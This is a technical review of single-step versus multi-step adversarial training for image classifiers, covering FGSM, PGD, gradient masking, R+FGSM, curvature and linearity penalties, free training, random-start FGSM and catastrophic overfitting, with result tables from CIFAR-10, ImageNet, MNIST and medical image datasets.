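The gradient at the clean image points toward the error. The margin's slope there is −6, so a straight-line approximation predicts a margin of −5 at s = 1. The margin actually stops falling halfway and is back at 1 by s = 1, so FGSM steps over the error. PGD, starting at the clean image and moving a quarter of the way with each step, would find an error on its first step and reach the worst point on its second.

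The line from the clean image to the FGSM point crosses the decision boundary twice. The model classifies both ends correctly but misclassifies a pocket of points between them. A flat boundary could not produce this pattern, so the boundary must bend within the perturbation region.

Several observations of real networks are consistent with a fold. An attack with half the training radius would land in the middle of the fold, which may be why Kurakin and colleagues' networks became robust only at the radius used in training. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) describes label leaking as higher accuracy under large perturbations than under smaller ones, which a fold would also produce. In the illustration, the loss gradient at the FGSM point points back toward the clean image, opposite to the gradient there. This could explain the negative correlation reported in 2017.

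Vivek and Babu (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*. They trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and measured the average loss under FGSM steps of increasing size. Larger steps always raised the loss in the PGD-trained network but not in the FGSM-trained one. After 4,000 weight updates of FGSM training, FGSM and PGD examples at 8/255 produced similar losses, but by 60,000 updates the PGD examples produced much higher losses.

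A fold along the FGSM line cannot explain every failure. Kurakin and colleagues' network trained with the least-likely-class attack stayed about 74% accurate under that attack at radii of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. It had few additional errors at those points along the attack's path, yet the iterative version reduced its accuracy to 3.0% at a radius of 8/255. Training at many radii seems to have left most of the errors away from that path.

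### Loss surfaces and misleading gradients

Tramèr and colleagues examined this side region in the same kind of network, an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the least-likely-class attack. They plotted the loss at

x + ε₁ · g + ε₂ · g⊥,

where g is the sign of the network's own gradient and g⊥ is a perpendicular direction that also leads to errors. They took g⊥ from the gradient of another Inception network. The surface bent sharply close to the image, and the slope there was a poor guide to where the loss was high farther away.

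Measurements on 1,000 test images supported the plots. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack produced on average 19% as much loss as a strong iterative attack. After one-step training, it produced only 7%. The average cosine between the one-step and iterative perturbations also fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so the one-step attack was starting in a less useful direction. The illustration differs in that the direction is right and only the step is too long.

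The gradients had not simply vanished. Their average length was 0.17 in the trained network, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary one.

Another test searched for mutually perpendicular perturbations that followed the gradient closely enough to be likely to cause errors. At radii of 10 and 16, about 80% of images had no such perturbation that caused an error, while most of the others had at least 90. The network's gradients therefore pointed clearly toward large error regions near some images but were misleading near most others.

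The ImageNet network had not been trained on plain FGSM, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same effect with FGSM on MNIST. The loss from FGSM, as a percentage of the loss from the iterative attack, fell in every network they trained, from 17% to 0% in one and from 25% to 0% in another. They used the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so label leaking cannot explain the result. The percentage remained highest, at 16%, in a fully connected network that was already close to linear.

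### Attacks borrowed from other networks

If a network's own gradients are misleading, an attacker can compute a perturbation on another network and transfer it. The table compares error rates for Tramèr and colleagues' two Inception v3 networks under versions of the least-likely-class attack, all at a radius of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained with one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
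| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, gradient from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random shift, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Using another network's gradient made the FGSM attack weaker against the ordinary network but stronger against the FGSM-trained one. The difference was larger for the wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM. Its accuracy was 95.1% on FGSM examples made with its own gradient, but 53.7% on those made with an ordinary network's gradient. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports a similar drop for another FGSM-trained Wide ResNet, from 94.2% to 51.7%.

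Tramèr and colleagues also found that one-step adversarial examples made with the trained network were weak against undefended networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those made with the ordinary Inception v3. The researchers conclude that training had made the attack itself less effective, as well as teaching the network to resist familiar examples.

Poor transfer alone does not establish gradient masking, because examples from PGD-trained networks can also transfer poorly. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary wide network kept 75.8% accuracy on FGSM examples from an FGSM-trained network and 80.6% on those from a PGD-trained one. The gap was larger when the target was PGD-trained, with 86.2% accuracy on examples from the FGSM-trained network and 67.0% on examples from a separate PGD-trained network.

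PGD examples computed on one FGSM-trained wide network also reduced the accuracy of a second, independently trained one to 0.0%, which shows that the hidden errors were not unique to one set of weights. The same happened between two ordinary wide networks, so FGSM training had not removed this shared vulnerability.

### R+FGSM

Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack called R+FGSM to get away from the sharp curvature near the image before computing a gradient. It first moves every pixel up or down by α at random, then uses the rest of the allowed change for an FGSM step:

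x′ = x + α · sign(z), with z drawn from a normal distribution,

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ℓ(x′, y)).

The random step and the gradient step together change each pixel by at most ε, and the attack requires only one gradient. With α = ε/2, the least-likely-class version raised the trained Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps produced an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step was more useful on this network than one that followed the gradient. On Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps were more effective, with an error rate of 41.6% compared with 37.5% for the random start.

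R+FGSM also takes a shorter gradient step, which could help it land inside a fold. In the illustration, the random shift barely changes s because about half the pixels move with the FGSM direction and half move against it. If the gradient direction stays the same, the half-length step ends near s = 0.5, where the network makes an error. Step length is unlikely to be the main explanation on ImageNet, because the trained network resisted ordinary one-step attacks at both half and full radius.

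Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 95.0% accuracy even when the attack added a random shift before the gradient step. They describe the shift only as small. If it was much smaller than ε/2, the gradient step would have been close to full length and could still have passed over the points the network misclassifies.

Tramèr and colleagues favored ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of its attacks from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so changes to the trained network's gradients cannot weaken those attacks. For Inception v3, this method lowered the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. The one-step attack's loss rose from 7% of the iterative attack's loss to 13% or 18%, depending on the networks used. But attacks with access to the network's own weights still succeeded if they took several steps or started with a random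 shift.

Training directly on R+FGSM examples produced mixed results. *Defensive Quantization* found that it raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on transferred FGSM examples from 51.65% to 87.4%. The same table also gives 51.65% for the R+FGSM-trained network under an FGSM attack generated from that network, so one of the two matching figures may be a copying error. The comparison tested only FGSM attacks.

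Tramèr and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with R+FGSM for 100 epochs. It correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples, but only 18.0% of images perturbed by 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues later identified R+FGSM's restricted random start and step size as the difference between it and their own method.

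## Training with one attack step and with many

To find out how the number of attack steps affects the boundary, researchers have to keep the rest of the training the same. Vivek and Babu also varied the share of clean images, keeping about half of them in their FGSM batches and replacing them all in their PGD batches. Between 2019 and 2021, other groups trained the same network on the same images and varied only the attack.

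PGD can change direction after each small step to move toward an error. PGD training therefore corrects errors wherever this search finds them, while FGSM training corrects only those reached by one large step in a fixed direction.

### The gap between the loss and its tangent plane

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line approximation. At an image x, that approximation is the tangent plane ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x). They searched the box of allowed perturbations for the point where the loss is farthest from the plane:

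γ(ε, x) = max over δ in Δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

The gap γ is zero if the loss is exactly linear throughout the box. It covers every point an attacker can reach, whereas the input Hessian describes the loss only near one point.

They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, using PGD with 1 to 16 steps, and tracked γ on the training images. They measured robust accuracy with a 200-step attack against every wrong class, using 20 random restarts.

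| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Order of magnitude of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% | 10 |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% | 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% | 0.1 |

A difference of 10 in cross-entropy corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in the probability of the correct class, and a difference of 0.1 to a factor of about 1.1. FGSM's straight-line approximation was therefore useless for the networks trained with one or two steps and fairly accurate for the others. Almost all of the improvement came between 2 and 4 steps, and going from 4 to 16 raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

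Other researchers have trained robust networks with two steps, so the threshold is not general. It may depend on step size. In other CIFAR-10 runs, Qin and colleagues used an attack step of 0.1, more than three times the radius of 8/255. A first step that long pushes every pixel to the edge of its allowed range, wherever it started, and a two-step attack then has only one step left to correct a bad first step.

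### Penalizing the gap

The gap also limits how much damage an attack can do. For any perturbation in the box,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The first term on the right is the change in loss that the slope predicts, and the second is the largest error in such a prediction. Local linearity regularization penalizes both. At each training step, it uses a few gradient steps to search for the perturbation with the largest gap, then adjusts the weights to lower

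ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|,

where δ is the perturbation it found, and λ and μ set the strength of the penalties. The network never trains directly on the loss at an attacked image.

Qin and colleagues compared the gap penalty alone with adversarial training, giving each two search steps. Robust accuracy was 0% with adversarial training and 44.5% with the gap penalty. The gaps in the penalized network were similar to those after adversarial training with 20 steps. With a single search step, however, the penalty achieved a robust accuracy of only 1.6%, so it still needed more than one step to search for nonlinearity.

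A WideResNet-28-8 trained with longer searches and both penalties reached 51.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.8% for adversarial training and 45.4% for CURE. All three networks used a smooth version of the ReLU.

On ImageNet at radius 4/255, the regularized network reached 47.0% robust accuracy and the adversarially trained one 39.7%. The regularized network needed two search steps instead of 30, which shortened training from 36 hours to 7 on the same hardware. At 16/255, both networks had about 6% robust accuracy, and the regularized one was 13 points less accurate on clean images.

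These results are good evidence that a nearly linear loss makes a network robust, but they do not separate curvature from slope. Qin and colleagues show that, for cross-entropy, a small gap also forces the slope to be small. If a quadratic approximation of the loss is exact and the network gives the correct class probability p, then

|δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2γ/p).

With p = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, the slope can change the loss by at most 0.5 anywhere in the box. A penalty on γ alone therefore reduces the loss's steepness as well as its curvature. Adding the explicit slope penalty still raised robust accuracy from 49.4% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 41.3% to 47.0% on ImageNet.

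*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) later proposed penalizing the same kind of gap and rescaling the attack step to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

### How curvature separates the two attacks

A large gap shows that a straight-line approximation is poor, but it doesn't explain how FGSM and PGD produce different perturbations. In *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020) attribute the difference to curvature along the FGSM direction.

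Suppose PGD starts at the clean image, where the gradient is g. Its first step follows sign(g), just as FGSM does, but moves each pixel by only α. The gradient at the new point is approximately

g + αH sign(g),

where H is the input Hessian. If the loss has no curvature in the FGSM direction, the second term is zero and PGD ends at the same corner of the box as FGSM. If the curvature is large, the second term can outweigh g in some pixels and reverse their direction.

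For example, suppose an image has two pixels and a gradient of (1, 0.2), and the gradient after half a step is (0.9, −0.3). FGSM changes the pixels by (ε, ε). PGD with two half-length steps changes them by (ε/2, ε/2) after the first step and (ε, 0) in total after the second. Gradient values near zero change sign most easily, and an image with 3,072 values can have many of them.

Huang and colleagues measured this effect as the length of the change in the gradient over a full FGSM step:

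‖∇ℓ(x + ε · sign(g)) − ∇ℓ(x)‖.

During FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this quantity surged when accuracy against PGD attacks collapsed. The quantity stayed small throughout PGD training.

They then added the quantity to FGSM training as a penalty. This penalty directly discourages folds, because the gradient reverses between the two ends of a fold. CURE penalizes a similar change in the gradient but trains on clean images instead of attacked ones.

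The table gives their results at radius 8/255. The last column is the distance from an image to the nearest boundary DeepFool found, divided by the length of the image vector.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 23.7% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| FGSM | 84.9% | 90.8% | 9.1% | 2.2% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 50.6% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| FGSM with curvature penalty | 78.9% | 51.0% | 45.8% | 22.8% |

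FGSM training left the boundary closer to the images than ordinary training did, while PGD training moved it several times farther away. With the penalty, FGSM training moved the boundary at least as far away as PGD training did.

The average change in the gradient was 0.487 for the PGD-trained ResNet-18 and 0.324 for the penalized one. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other networks. In all six, the penalized version had the smaller change in gradient and was more accurate under PGD, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. Attacks computed on other networks were less effective against the penalized network than attacks using its own gradients, so there was no sign of gradient masking. Training with the penalty took 106 minutes, about half as long as with 20-step PGD.

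Like CURE, the penalty can also make the loss less steep. Still, the experiment shows that one attack step can be enough to train a robust network if something else keeps the loss from bending.

FGSM training does not always need this help. On MNIST, a network trained with plain FGSM at radius 0.1 was 97.1% accurate against PGD attacks at that radius, compared with 97.4% for a PGD-trained network.

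### Slices through a collapsing boundary

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using FGSM with a random start. To examine the decision boundary, they plotted slices of image space with one axis along the FGSM direction and the other along a random direction.

In a slice of input space through a picture of a dog, just before the collapse, the network labeled both the clean image and the FGSM point correctly. After it trained on that FGSM point, a stretch of errors appeared between the two, although both ends were still correct. The stretch widened as training continued. This is a real example of the fold in the earlier illustration.

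Kim and colleagues measured how common such folds were among the images that the network labeled correctly both when clean and after a full FGSM step. They tested 100 points along each step and defined distortion as the share of these images that the network mislabeled at any point in between.

Distortion appeared at the 22nd epoch, when accuracy under PGD fell sharply. It vanished between the 45th and 72nd epochs, and the network recovered its robustness. Distortion then returned, and the network never recovered again. Distortion never appeared in 200 epochs of training with two-step PGD or with TRADES, a multi-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

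Kim and colleagues suggest that the distorted boundary may cause the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) complicate that account with a finer measurement in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They trained the same architecture with zero-start FGSM, which collapsed at the 13th epoch. They then repeated the training from the 12th epoch and tested the network after successive batches, with 196 batches in each epoch.

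| Batches after restarting | Accuracy under PGD | Errors along the FGSM direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 140 | Robust | More common after long steps than short ones |
| 140 to 392 | Falls to zero | Less common than before, at every step length |
| 392 to 784 | Stays at zero | Most common at about 20% of the full step |

Between batches 140 and 392, the boundary moved closer to the images, and DeepFool needed more iterations to reach it, which suggests the boundary had become less flat. But FGSM steps of every length caused fewer errors. The new errors must have been away from the FGSM direction, where PGD could find them. A fold appeared along the FGSM line only later.

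In this run, the fold looks more like a later stage of the collapse than its cause. The two studies used different starting points for FGSM and measured different things. Average accuracy at a few step lengths could miss folds that affected only a small share of images.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found a collapse without any fold. They trained a network on examples from a single step of DeepFool, which chooses a different step length for each image. Accuracy under PGD fell to zero over about 30 epochs, and the boundary again moved closer to the images. But longer steps were still more effective than shorter ones, so the training attack failed because its steps had become too short rather than because they passed over the errors.

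### Testing points along the step

If the main problem is that FGSM's single step passes over points the network mislabels, checking points along the step should help. Kim and colleagues divided each FGSM step into equal parts and checked the network's label at the end of each part. They trained on the first mislabeled point, or on the end point of the full step if the network labeled every point correctly. The extra checks need only forward passes through the network.

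The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at radius 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 3.2 |
| FGSM, three points tested | 87.7% | 50.5% | 32.3% | 3.9 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 86.6% | 49.7% | 34.8% | 4.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 11.1 |

The method prevented the collapse without using additional gradients for the attack. It also shortened the average step, so the researchers ran a control in which every image in an epoch got the same step length, equal to that average. This network still collapsed, so the benefit came from choosing a different length for each image, based on where its errors were.

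The remaining gap of about seven points from seven-step PGD suggests that the attack's direction also matters. Testing more points on a line cannot find errors on either side of it, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's measurements suggest that such errors can come first. The shorter steps also give the network easier training examples, which may explain both its lower robust accuracy and its higher clean accuracy.

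### "Free" training as an intermediate case

In *free* adversarial training, the attack takes one step per weight update, as in FGSM training, but builds on its earlier steps. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, which uses the backward pass for the weight update to compute the gradient for the pixels too. It trains on each batch m times in a row, updating both the weights and the perturbation on every pass. The next batch starts with the final perturbation from the previous batch.

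An attack therefore takes several steps, each against slightly different weights. Every step has length ε and the perturbation is zero at the start of training, so each pixel's change is always −ε, 0 or ε. When the gradient for a changed pixel reverses sign, the next step returns that pixel to its original value. This lets the attack undo a step that went too far, which FGSM cannot do.

On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 reached 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for a network trained with seven-step PGD. Free training took 785 minutes, almost the same as ordinary training, while PGD training took 5,418. With m = 2, which allows only two updates to the perturbation on each batch, accuracy was 33.9%.

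Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around two test images for the free and PGD-trained networks. The loss surfaces were smooth for both networks, and the loss changed most along the attack direction, as expected if the gradients are informative. Two images are weak evidence, but results from stronger attacks support the same conclusion. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the free network's accuracy only to 46.2%.

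Networks with similar surfaces can still differ in robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST with 20-step PGD, some at radius 0.1 and some at 0.2. During an attack, the loss rose similarly in both kinds of network and the gradients at successive steps were about equally aligned, but robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps an attack needed to change the label distinguished them better, probably because it depends on the boundary's distance as well as its shape.

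Free training is also less reliable than PGD training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it can also end in catastrophic overfitting. In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues used several methods to train a ResNet-18 on PathMNIST, a dataset of small tissue images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.4% with zero-start FGSM, 31.6% with free training, 40.8% with two-step PGD and 50.7% with ten-step PGD.

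### Newer networks and datasets

Teymourian and colleagues also tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, in both directions along the FGSM line. Accuracy was low after a step of 2/255 forward or 6/255 backward, but unexpectedly high after 6/255 forward or 2/255 backward. The boundary had bent around the line in several places. The forward errors occurred a quarter of the way along the training step, close to the 20% that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had found five years earlier.

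The 2026 experiments cover more kinds of data and networks than the earlier ones, and they include ViT-Small, a small vision transformer. The table shows accuracies at radius 8/255.

| Dataset and network | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under AutoAttack | Two-step PGD-trained, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, ResNet-18 | 80.8% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| TissueMNIST, ResNet-18 | 81.4% | 0.0% | 46.8% |
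| Tiny ImageNet, SENet-18 | 20.8% | 14.2% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Small | 25.4% | 21.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Small | 11.4% | 8.3% | 8.6% |
| PathMNIST, ViT-Small | 82.4% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

FGSM training produced almost the same robust accuracy as two-step PGD unless it collapsed, in which case its robust accuracy was 35 to 47 points lower. The number of steps therefore seems to matter mainly because it determines whether the network collapses, although on PathMNIST the ResNet-18 gained about another ten points when trained with ten steps instead of two.

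The loss of the transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 appears to have been nearly linear within the box. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM-trained transformer was 25.4% accurate under both FGSM and ten-step PGD. Teymourian and colleagues also compared the gradients at the start and end of each training attack. The cosine between them stayed close to 1 for transformers but could drop to about 0.7 for ResNets. It fell toward zero whenever a network collapsed, so it cannot have stayed high throughout the FGSM run on PathMNIST.

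This is limited evidence that transformers resist the problem. Small transformers do poorly on small datasets, and FGSM training lowered the CIFAR-10 transformer's clean accuracy from 73.0% to 38.0%. A network that fits its training data so loosely may have been less able to bend its boundary around individual images. On PathMNIST, the same kind of transformer reached a clean accuracy of 80.9% with ordinary training, and FGSM training failed much as it did for the ResNet.

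## Adding a random start to FGSM training

FGSM training and free adversarial training both take one attack step per weight update. Free training usually produces a robust network, but FGSM training with a zero start often produces one that fails under PGD. In 2020, Wong and colleagues traced the difference to where the attack starts. Free training begins each batch with the perturbation left over from the previous batch. Because that perturbation belongs to other images, they saw little reason to think it was a good first guess for the new ones. They suspected that it helped only because it moved the attack's starting point away from the clean image, and that random noise would work as well.

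R+FGSM had already combined a random shift with a single gradient step, but training on it gave little protection against PGD. Wong and colleagues drew the shift from a different distribution and took a longer gradient step.

### The algorithm

For each batch of images x with labels y, training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a new perturbation δ, choosing each entry independently and uniformly between −ε and ε.
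2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ using the current weights, and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss at x + δ.

The network trains only on attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had averaged the clean and attacked losses. The step size α can differ from the radius ε. If the random shift does not change the signs of the gradient, a fraction α/(2ε) of the pixel values end at the edge of their allowed range. That is half for α = ε, 62.5% for α = 1.25ε and all for α = 2ε. The changes to the other pixel values are spread evenly between α − ε and ε in the direction of the gradient.

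### Results on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 at radius 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. The FGSM step size was 8/255 unless the table gives another.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
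| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Changing only FGSM's starting point raised robust accuracy from 0% to more than 40% without increasing training time. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked almost as well as starting from random noise, which suggests that the exact starting point matters little as long as it isn't zero.

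A random start is not enough to make the network robust if the step is too large. Wong and colleagues tried steps from 1/255 to 16/255, with three runs of each. Robust accuracy rose until the step reached 10/255, but every step above 11/255 left the network with no robustness.

A random start makes FGSM training work, but not as well as PGD training. The paper describes the two as equally effective, which holds when FGSM training is compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training on a different network under a weaker attack. In Wong and colleagues' own runs, however, PGD training was 4.6 points better than the best FGSM training. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) found a slightly larger gap under the same test in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*. Random-start FGSM reached 46.14%, almost exactly the original result, while PGD training with a longer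 schedule reached 51.74%.

### Where the time savings came from

Wong and colleagues reported training a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with more than 80 hours for the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. Most of this saving came not from FGSM but from two techniques used in DAWNBench, a competition for training ordinary networks quickly. One is a cyclic learning rate, which steadily raises the size of the weight updates to a maximum and then lowers it back to zero, so that training needs far fewer epochs. The other is doing much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

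The next table compares the time each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy when it had both techniques.

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 |

Free, FGSM and PGD training take times per epoch in the ratio 1 : 1.9 : 8.0, close to the 1 : 2 : 8 expected from counting gradients. But FGSM needed more epochs than PGD, so it reached the target less than three times as fast. The rest of the saving over the 80-hour run came from the two techniques and a smaller network. Ecosyste.ms' *Fast adversarial training using FGSM*, a copy of the notes that accompany Wong and colleagues' code, recommends the techniques even to people who plan to keep using PGD.

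On ImageNet, ResNet-50 networks trained with random-start FGSM and with free training had similar robust accuracy. At radius 2/255, it was 43.4% for FGSM and 43.3% for free training. At 4/255, it was 30.2% and 31.1%. On four graphics cards, FGSM training took 12 hours with 16-bit arithmetic, while free training took 39 hours with it and 52 without it. The FGSM networks were 3.5 to 5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the free-trained networks.

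These results show that the method can work on large photographs from 1,000 classes. The test is milder than the one on CIFAR-10 because FGSM training is less likely to fail at these smaller radii. Wong and colleagues also did not train an ImageNet network with ordinary PGD for comparison.

### Exact verification on MNIST

Earlier networks trained with FGSM had seemed robust until stronger attacks broke them. To rule out the same mistake, Wong and colleagues used a method that does not rely on gradients to find errors. A small ReLU network is piecewise linear, so checking whether any perturbation in the box changes the label can be written as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimization problem in which some variables, here the on-or-off state of each ReLU, must be whole numbers. If the solver finishes, it either finds a perturbation that changes the label or proves that none exists.

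They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST at radius 0.3, one with random-start FGSM and one with 40-step PGD.

| Training | PGD attack, radius 0.3 | PGD attack, radius 0.1 | Verified, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 88.77% | 97.53% | 96.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 89.90% | 97.66% | 96.7% |

At radius 0.1, exact verification found a higher error rate than the PGD attack did, by 0.7 percentage points for the FGSM-trained network and 1 point for the PGD-trained one. FGSM training therefore did not make errors harder for PGD to find at that radius.

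The calculation was too large to finish at 0.3, the training radius, so it could not rule out errors outside the verified box. It would still have found a fold like the one in the earlier illustration, where errors begin 21% of the way along the FGSM step. At a radius of 0.3, that is a change of 0.063 per pixel, well inside the box. The result is weaker evidence about photographs, because MNIST networks can rely on pixel thresholds. Networks for CIFAR-10 were too large to verify in this way.

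### How to draw the random start

Wong and colleagues also wanted to know why their random start worked when R+FGSM had not. R+FGSM, as Tramèr and colleagues defined it, leaves each pixel with a change of −ε, 0 or ε, because its random shift and its gradient step are both ε/2 long. (Wong and colleagues' appendix prints the formula without the sign function, which would make the shifts normally distributed, but their description of the starts as lying on the surface of a cube matches the original.)

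The two methods differ in both the start and the step, so the researchers tested all four combinations on MNIST at radius 0.3. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy over ten runs.

| Random start, per pixel | Step | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 or 0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58% | 36.06 |
| −0.15 or 0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53% | 32.48 |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92% | 10.40 |
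| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21% | 0.75 |

With a standard deviation of 36 points around an average of 35, some networks must have been fairly robust and others hardly robust at all, although only the random seed differed. This variation may be why Tramèr and colleagues, who reported on a single network, had such a low opinion of R+FGSM training.

Changing the start from two values to a uniform distribution raised the average by 38 points with the short step and by 60 with the long one. Both differences are more than three times their standard error. Lengthening the step helped only when the start was uniform. With the two-valued start, the average was eight points lower with the longer step, but the runs varied enough that this could easily be chance.

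The size of the typical shift can't account for this, because the root-mean-square change per pixel is similar for both starts, at 0.15 for the two-valued start and 0.3/√3, or about 0.17, for the uniform one. The starts differ more in variety, since a uniform start can give a pixel any value in its allowed range. But the uniform start also allows shifts up to twice as large, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of variety from that of maximum shift size.

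### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues followed a zero-start run on CIFAR-10 and saw the network become moderately robust, then lose all its robustness within a couple of epochs. They named this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

The network has overfitted to the FGSM attack, and its accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training data and worse on new data.

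Wong and colleagues plotted the errors under FGSM and PGD during training, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion later reported figures for the same kind of curve. In their zero-start run, the two attacks were almost equally effective for more than 20 epochs, with the average loss under PGD at most 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around the 23rd epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

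The drop is steeper than a plot with one point per epoch can show. Pan repeated zero-start training in 2026 and saved the network every 25 batches. The collapse took 75 batches, or about a fifth of an epoch. Clean accuracy did not reveal it, rising from 73% to 80% over a 100-batch interval that included much of the collapse.

"A sudden fall to about zero" is imprecise, so Pan defines catastrophic overfitting with thresholds that can be checked in a training log. Accuracy under ten-step PGD must drop by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while accuracy under FGSM stays above 30%. The last condition excludes runs in which training has failed altogether.

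Besides a zero start and a long step, the notes that Ecosyste.ms copied list three choices that make a collapse more likely: random starts that cover only part of the box, training for many epochs, and finishing with very small weight updates. The last two apply even to the recommended version of the method. When Li and colleagues trained 25 networks with a random start and a 100-epoch schedule, all of them had collapsed by the 70th epoch. The 30-epoch schedule saves time and also often ends training before a collapse happens.

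Even the short runs may collapse temporarily. Li and colleagues compared a successful 30-epoch run with a failed one, testing both every ten batches over the last five epochs. The successful network also lost its robustness abruptly, but regained it within a few batches. Tests at the end of each epoch had not detected this.

### A cheap test and early stopping

The drop in accuracy against PGD is so large that a small test can detect it. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues attacked one batch of training images with five steps of PGD from a single start. If accuracy on these attacked images had suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the network from before the drop.

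With a batch of 128 images and a true accuracy of 40%, the measured accuracy varies by about four percentage points by chance, which is small compared with a fall to zero. The test needs five attack gradients, while an epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 needs nearly 800 gradients in total, so the test adds less than 1% to the computation.

Early stopping recovers part of the lost robustness. The zero-start network kept 38.86% robust accuracy instead of 0%, and the random-start network with a step of 16/255 kept 40.38%. Both were below the 46.06% of the best run that did not collapse, and they classified only about 71% of clean images correctly. Judging by the training times, the runs stopped after about 19 and 22 of their 30 epochs, when the weight updates were still large, so they missed the considerable improvement that usually comes as the updates shrink near the end of training.

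When robust accuracy fell during a random-start run, Li and colleagues trained on ten-step PGD examples until it recovered, instead of stopping. They tested the network on held-out images every 20 batches and switched to PGD if robust accuracy had dropped by more than ten points. This let them finish a schedule that would otherwise have ended in collapse, and it raised robust accuracy from 46.1% to 48.4%. Training took 28 minutes instead of 12, mainly because it ran for more epochs. A network tested just after such a recovery had 39.4% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 38.7% under a different kind of attack, so its robustness extended beyond PGD.

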